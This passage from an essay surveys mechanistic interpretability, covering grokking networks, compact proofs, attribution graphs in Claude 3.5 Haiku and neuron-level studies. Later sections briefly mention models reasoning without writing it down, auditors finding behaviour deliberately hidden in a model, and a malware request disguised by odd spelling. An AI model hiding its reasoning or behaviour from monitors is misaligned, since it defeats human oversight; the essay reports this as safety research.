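Christiano's main evidence for the first claim is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have come across. This is some reason for optimism, but people found most of those results by hand, and results found that way are probably more likely to have explanations that people can also find by hand. Training produces its results through an enormous number of small adjustments to the weights. It could easily produce regularities that have a reason, as Gowers's principle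 suggests, but finding that reason could take far more resources than training the network did.

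## Small neural networks that have been explained in full

Researchers have explained the behaviour of a few small networks with a manageable amount of work. The best-known one adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and worked out which algorithm its weights carry out. Other researchers have spent almost four years testing and correcting that explanation.

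### Addition modulo 113

The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112. For 100 and 20, the right answer is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. People do the same kind of sum with hours when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

The network is a small transformer, the type used in most language models, and has about 227,000 weights. It turns each input into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer combines these lists, setting how much each input contributes, and 512 neurons process the result. The last weights turn the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

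The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. The network uses five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, each number is 14 steps further round than the one before, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. The number 100 is therefore 1,400 steps round, or twelve full turns and 44 steps. The number 20 is 280 steps round, or two full turns and 54 steps. Adding the remaining 44 and 54 steps gives 98, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98.

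The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (−0.990, 0.139) for 20, so the formula gives 0.760 − 0.089, or about 0.67, which is the cosine of 7's position. A similar formula gives the sine.

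The last weights compare this position with that of every possible answer. Each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are on opposite sides. One circle is not enough, because 7 and 15 are only one step apart on the first circle, but adding the cosines from all the circles separates them. If all five circles count equally, the scores are as follows.

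| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 | Score for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 23 does, so 7 wins comfortably.

### Tests of the explanation

If the explanation is right, the network should depend on the five frequencies and on little else. Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss, the error that training reduces. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the computation had been making the network slightly worse. When they removed the sines and cosines of all five frequencies from the neurons' outputs, the network did worse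 than guessing.

The fit is close but not perfect. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas did not change accuracy. The other 79 follow such a formula less closely.

The explanation also accounted for the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs. The team deleted the five frequencies from the network at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not depend on them. Over the next 8,000, deleting them made its performance on the training examples worse and worse, although its accuracy on new pairs had barely changed. The new algorithm was developing alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

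*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even larger gap between the structure networks had learned and their performance. The training data for its simpler networks contained so many wrong answers that the networks scored only 0.40% on modular addition. Idealised copies of these networks, built from the positions on the circle that they had learned, scored 95.8%.

### Clocks and pizzas

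Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm above the Clock and found another, the Pizza, in a similar network with fixed attention. The Pizza takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum.

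When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Small changes to the set-up could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

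Both teams had also identified what went into the neurons and what came out without explaining how the neurons did the arithmetic in between. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron in a Pizza network contributes a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which is proportional to the cosine the algorithm needs.

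Yip and colleagues also corrected the Pizza account. The network's overall scores fitted the Clock formula better, because most neurons carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the trouble with opposite numbers. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

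In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the right one. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. In most of the designs they tried, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so the explanation stays short as the number of possible sums increases.

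Later work has found circles in other settings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tried several alternatives to the usual training method, and every resulting network fell on the Clock side of a measure devised by Zhong and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully explained why training produces circles. In Søgaard's terms, some of the networks' training-opacity remains, even though most of their inference-opacity is gone.

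### Proofs that use an explanation

People can find an explanation convincing even when it leaves a lot out, so researchers have looked for a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of networks to prove that they reach a minimum accuracy. This can be proved without an explanation by running the network on every input, but an accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof.

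The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and pick out the largest. Each is a transformer with a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The 151 trained networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation is that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When two of the numbers differ by 1, the larger gets about 3.4 times as much attention.

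There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. A proof can check fewer of them because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the order of the numbers makes no difference, and the network correctly answers 40 for both 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. It must then also be right about 5, 9, 40, 12, because the evidence there for 40 over any other answer is the average of the evidence in the other two cases, multiplied by a positive number. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It accounts for order by assuming the worst arrangement, and saves more work by calculating each part of the network once and reusing the results.

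Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The team tried 102 strategies. The table gives average results for four of them, with the amount of arithmetic rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column shows how many separate numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions.

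| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Proofs of the same kind and length usually gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues call some of this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one very simple task.

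A later study of a harder task shows that the method can expose a bad explanation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circle algorithm to networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up for five and six objects and reached different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both had missed much of the networks' internal structure. It proposed a fuller explanation and derived good guarantees from it for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks where the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

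### The price of a survey

Proof length measures how much computation it takes to survey a network. In the model from earlier, c falls from 140 trillion operations to 34 million if the agent accepts a guarantee of 95.3% instead of 99.9%. At a billion operations a second, that cuts the time from 39 hours to a thirtieth of a second.

The time saved grows quickly with the size of the task. If the networks read ten numbers instead of four, running them on every possible input would take about 770 million years at the same speed. The second proof in the table would take about a fifth of a second, though its guarantee might be weaker.

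Running every input, the method in the first row of the table, is also the closest to a literal survey. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a record of every calculation a network does on one input is a formal proof of its output for that input, but usually a poor explanation. Running every input produces nearly 17 million such records. Someone who had read them all would be like Beisbart's Susan, who checked every step of a simulation and still didn't understand it. If the measure is right, understanding reduces the number of steps anyone has to follow.

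But proof length doesn't include the work of finding the explanation. Computing was a small part of that work for the addition networks. Yip and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on one graphics card to train each network and less than 1,000 hours for all their experiments. The researchers' own labor was probably a larger part. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though they already knew the task and the mathematics of circles. The team with the X-ray networks didn't have this advantage, because nobody could tell them what the networks were supposed to have found.

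### Small errors that add up

The guarantee gets worse as the proofs get shorter because no explanation fits a network exactly. In the networks that pick the largest number, the part of the attention calculation that depends on size is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part. The smaller parts hardly affect the answers, but a proof has to account for them.

Gross and colleagues could calculate the combined leftovers exactly by multiplying several tables of weights together. To save that work, they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

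The difference between typical and worst cases explains why. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10 in either direction. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100 in that direction. A proof that contains no information about how the errors combine can only guarantee that the total is no larger than 100. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. The rectangles in their main network were off by 3% to 5%, but their fast proof could only show that the error was at most 48% to 70%.

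For networks this small, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since anyone who wants a better guarantee can do the multiplication or run every input. In a large network with many layers, that could take far more computation than anyone has. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short description, in terms people can understand, of why such errors don't build up. The leftovers would then be like a long series of coin tosses, with nothing in them to explain. People could still calculate that the errors cancel, but they could never give a short reason why these particular ones do.

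This would matter less if people accepted estimates in place of proofs, as Gross and colleagues suggest. The algorithm for random networks mentioned earlier, from ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, shows that people can sometimes predict the overall effect of unstructured weights without explaining each one. But the unexplained part of a trained network may not be random. A mechanism that operates only on very rare inputs could easily look like noise, and an estimate that treats it as noise would miss it.

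### From 10 weights to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's researchers have worked hardest on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They report that they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, but not the next one they studied in depth, which has 432.

The smallest of the three has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions where the network follows a simple formula, and worked out where each formula gives the wrong answer. This gave the error rate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The number of regions grows exponentially as the calculation gets deeper, so ARC also had to use approximate symmetries between regions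 for the 32-weight network, which takes three numbers.

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC knows roughly what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have many more connections and are hard to analyze this way. The researchers used what they had learned to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they can't match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of the larger one. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

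Readers have since made some progress. In the comment thread *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader describes a formula that closely fits four of the neurons, and another finds that removing almost any part of the network does serious damage. ARC asked whether the second reader could turn this into an estimate derived from the weights, but the reader had only a partial method so far.

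How hard a network is to explain doesn't depend on size alone, since the addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC could not explain. Part of the difference is that ARC wants an explanation that yields the network's accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues did not attempt. The addition network is probably also easier to explain because it repeats one mechanism at five frequencies.

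Some small networks may not contain a readable rule. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses a puzzle in which Stephen Casper trained a transformer to label inputs by a secret rule and asked people to recover the rule from the network. The two researchers credited with solving it never found the rule, but argued that recovering it from the network was intractable. Casper marked the puzzle as solved with an asterisk.

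## How much of a large language model can be explained

Nanda and colleagues could explain their addition network partly because they knew what it was supposed to do. A large language model answers questions on almost any subject, and nobody has a list of the algorithms it has learned. Researchers therefore look for parts with a recognisable meaning and trace how those parts produce one particular answer. They rarely try to explain a whole model at once.

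### More concepts than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation has been superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. For example, three concepts can share two neurons. If we treat the two neurons' activities as coordinates, the concepts can be three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

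A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later part of the network computes how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activity by the concept's matching coordinate and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, each gets 0.5 and C gets −1, so the result still shows which two are present. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in ordinary text.

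A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activities of the original neurons and rewrites them as a combination of patterns from a much longer list. The patterns are called features. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × feature activity,

where λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up in order to have fewer features active at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People or language models label the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate them.

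*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tested a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge constantly, even when someone asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's. So at least some of what a language model represents matches a human concept, though Alvarado and Humphreys had worried that it might not.

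Beckmann and Queloz mention that sparse autoencoders can split one concept into several features or pick up statistical artefacts. Researchers have also trained them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and common scores often failed to reveal this. A readable label is therefore weak evidence on its own. The bridge feature is more convincing because changing it changed the model's answers.

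### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

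The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process it. The team trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the layers of neurons do, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. About 235 of these are active for an average token. The copy isn't exact, so the team added "error nodes" that correct the features' errors on the prompt being studied. They also kept the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original run.

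With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If a feature has activity a and its connection to a later feature has weight w, it contributes

a × w

to the later feature's input, and that input is the sum of all such contributions. The team could therefore draw an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential features, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group similar features by hand.

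In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city. These and the Texas features together promote the answer "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both reasoning and something like memory.

Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model stopped naming capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

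This is a good explanation by Beisbart's standard because it let the team say what would have happened if one step had been different. The trace also required no knowledge of individual weights, which suggests that at least some of a commercial model's behaviour can be described readably at a larger scale than the weights.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a rough, subjective estimate for one model. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

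It is harder to give a single number for the computation left unexplained. On a normalised measure, the features failed to reproduce 21.7% of the output of Haiku's neuron layers. For a small experimental model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. These errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model with features instead of neurons and without error nodes, it chose the same next token only about half the time. (They tested it on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence, so the easiest ones did not count.)

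Another measure is the share of the influence on an answer that comes from the prompt through features, rather than from error nodes. In one example from the small model, that share was 61%. The other 39% came from error nodes, which are unexplained by definition.

None of these figures includes attention. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. But it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the graphs "essentially useless". In another case, someone had disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. The graph showed almost nothing but error nodes on the disguised words, so the team could not tell why the model refused.

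The labels can also be wrong. The researchers could check them for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer and partly by looking up that final digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. From examples of text alone, the researchers had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually means "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

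Using more features helps with only some of this. Ameisen and colleagues report "large but diminishing returns" from increasing their number. They also tested twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features became more specialised as their number grew. Larger sets of features were also slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes many layers later. The extra effort therefore produced a more accurate copy of the model's activity, but not necessarily a better account of how the model works.

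### Doubts about the whole project

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was first author of the work on the addition network, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now wants research it can test on practical tasks in today's models.

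One reason was a disappointing result from earlier in 2025. The team had tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples, but a linear probe did better. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

That result is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against the idea that networks are readable. The probe worked because the network contained information about harmful intent in a very simple form. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A probe would not have revealed a two-step inference like the one from Dallas to Austin.

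Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a language model is a complex system, like a brain, and that it may be impossible to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp. They also think years of work have produced little of practical use, and they recommend studying patterns across the whole network instead of building up from small parts.

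The track record is a fair reason to expect slow progress. The argument about compression is weaker because it applies only to an explanation of everything the model does, whereas the explanation of "Austin" fits in a sentence. Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation also assumes that large-scale patterns can be informative, so they disagree with the people they criticise mainly about where to look. That assumption is close to what Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata, and it weakens the case for Wolfram's expectation that trained networks have no general explanation.

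### Reading the neurons directly

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary because neurons looked too mixed to interpret, but Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for this, some of which he had helped to find. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

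Earlier scores were much lower. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used other models, tools and definitions, so the difference doesn't measure how much networks have changed.

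The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on choices that Cammarata describes openly, such as how much weak activity to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Cammarata treats the number as a rough guide. He says that most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose new uses developed from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, it would look like an arbitrary mixture.

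*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the Gospels and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

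Neurons can also be enough to trace a model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons control a model's answers on a grammar task. They also repeated the analysis of cities, states and capitals with neurons instead of learned features, which takes less work because nobody has to train a second network first. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially worse than learned features on all of their measures, so the results still depend heavily on the choice of method and test.

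The practical results are mixed too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had done at Google DeepMind. But neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model, which is closer to what a regulator would want from an explanation.

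### How many neurons one token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests how much of a network's activity matters. The model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activities in those experts to zero raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%.

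However, a small rise in average loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. If the usual loss is 2 per token, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which could be spread evenly over all tokens or come entirely from one token in a hundred whose loss rises by 5.8. In the second case, the model would give those tokens about 1/330 of the probability it gave them before. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about the choice of prompts. One of the original reasons for studying the insides of models was to explain surprising behaviour in new situations, so success on ordinary text may be weak evidence about the cases people worry about.

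*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the Goodfire result holds for models of different sizes by measuring how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if the loss could rise by at most 2.9%. In the four families of dense models (those that don't use a mixture of experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Size of models | Neurons needed per token |
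|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Suppose every neuron had a perfect one-line description and a person could read one line a second. Following a single token would take about four hours through the smallest Gemma model and over three days through the largest. For the largest model, the reader would then have 286,000 facts and would still have to work out how they fit together. So networks can become harder to survey as they grow, even if their parts are readable.

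The figures of 100 neurons in the grammar task and 286,000 in this test are consistent because they measure different things. Surveying everything that contributes to a prediction takes more work as the model grows, but an explanation of one choice, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural, can stay short. A responsible agent who needs to know only about that choice has little use for the larger figure, though it matters a lot to someone who wants to be sure that nothing else contributes to the prediction.

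### Networks built to be readable

Newman blamed the opacity of simulations on how people build them, and there is now some evidence that this applies to neural networks too. The neuron for cats and cars came from InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. This was an unintended side effect, since engineers had introduced the improvements to help deep networks learn.

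In 2025, OpenAI researchers did something similar on purpose by training small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were short enough to follow. In one task, the model had to close a quotation in a piece of Python code with the right mark, single or double. One part of the circuit detected that a quotation had started, another recorded which kind of mark opened it, and an attention layer copied this to the end.

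These readable models need at least a hundred times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones readable. Their approach moves work from examining the model to building it, as good software engineering does in Newman's argument, but it takes far more extra building work for the examination it saves. Their results show that a network can do a simple language task without being opaque, but not that a network as capable as today's best models could be built that way.

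### Reasoning that the model writes down

For several years there has been a much easier way to follow some of a model's steps. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can follow the subject can read it. A paragraph that takes a minute to read may represent quadrillions of arithmetic operations. But the written reasoning may leave out some of what led to the answer. Haiku, for instance, got from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas".

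This low-effort survey of a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Following a model's reasoning now takes more effort, even though tools for looking inside have improved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason those tools are now more urgent. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of networks, but has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour from a model's internal activity and finding its cause. The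 team also wants to describe models at several levels of abstraction.

The reasons Lindsey gives for this shift are mostly about deadlines. Companies need to know why a model misbehaved before they release the next one, and a complete explanation in ten years would not help with that. This shift and the one at Google DeepMind are therefore not necessarily admissions that full explanation is impossible. One would expect people to behave this way if the opacity were pragmatic, but also if it were ontological and they had not yet found out.

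### Whether AI has made explanations cheaper

AI has reduced the labour of describing single neurons. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 42 years of full-time work to describe a million. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run the experiments and write the descriptions. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activity predicted from its description. On text where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the repairable damage.

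Other tools translate the activity of many neurons at once. A 2026 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to find the root cause of misbehavior trained into a model. It succeeded more often than agents without them, and did not need the training data. This is encouraging because a responsible agent would ask why a model misbehaves.

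Putting the pieces together has also become easier, but by less. Another paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, from July 2026, describes a small and changing set of unspoken words inside a model that name the concepts it is reasoning with. These words are very readable, but they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to the researchers, as quoted by Viswanath. Viswanath experimented on the rest in a Llama model and found that it affects what the model does even when the model responds that it noticed nothing. The readable part may contain most of what matters for some questions, but this can't be assumed for all of them.

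Schliesser's problem of monitors that need monitoring also applies here. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder is the output of another neural network, and it may be fluent but wrong. Researchers can check the sentence by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's answer changes as expected, as they did with Texas and California. Checking every sentence this way would take much of the effort that the autoencoder saves.

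### What a plateau would prove

On the graded view, the unexplained share of a model should keep shrinking as researchers study it more if its opacity is pragmatic, and level off if part of it is ontological. The evidence so far doesn't show which is happening, because diminishing returns are compatible with both.

Suppose that 40% of a model's activity is unexplained, and that using ten times as many features reduces this to 20%. Perhaps every further tenfold increase halves the share again, to 10% and then 5%. Or perhaps 10% can never be explained and each increase removes two thirds of the rest, which gives about 13% and then 11%. The result of the first increase fits both cases. Even in the first case, where the unexplained share has no lower limit above zero, getting from 40% to 1% would take about 200,000 times as many features as at the start, which could be impractical.

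A plateau with one method would also be weak evidence about the model. Ameisen and colleagues got their largest improvement by letting each feature contribute to several layers, not by adding more features. In the example where 61% of the influence came through features, the figure was 37% for an older design with the same number of features. Someone who kept enlarging the older design might have concluded that most of the model could not be explained. The return to neurons could be an even bigger change of this kind, but inneratom-ai have not yet published their planned test of the 90% estimate.

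Some of the unexplained remainder may not hide a mechanism. If it is only noise, like the small errors in the networks that pick the largest number, the unexplained share would level off above zero even after researchers had explained everything that affects the answers. Researchers can't determine whether this is so from the size of the remainder, and would have to test what happens when it changes.

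A plateau that appeared with several quite different methods would be more informative, and would give a hospital or a regulator good reason to stop paying for explanations of that kind and rely on something else. It would not show that the opacity was ontological, because a new concept might make the unexplained part understandable. Ruling that out would take a proof that covers every possible method, and nobody has one for a language model.

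## Can a result be trusted if nobody has followed its steps?

A hospital that gives up on explaining a network needs another reason to trust the network's diagnoses. Philosophers have argued about what that reason could be since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match.

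### A proof too long to read

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. They proved that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that if four colours are enough for the map with that arrangement shrunk, they are also enough for the original. The shrunken map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it, and therefore for the original. This contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five colours. The computer checks took more than a thousand hours, partly because 14 regions around an arrangement can be coloured in 199,291 ways.

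In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it is right. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People believed it because they thought computers were reliable, a judgment that rests on physics and engineering. Tymoczko compared these people to imaginary Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" counts as a step in a proof. The main difference is that people have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon.

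Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Mathematicians already relied on pencils, paper and colleagues to check long arguments. For Teller, a computer is one more means of surveying, so Appel and Haken had changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof.

Teller's reply works well for proofs because a proof is correct if every step is, whoever or whatever does the checking. It applies less well to neural networks, which can give a wrong diagnosis even if all their arithmetic is right.

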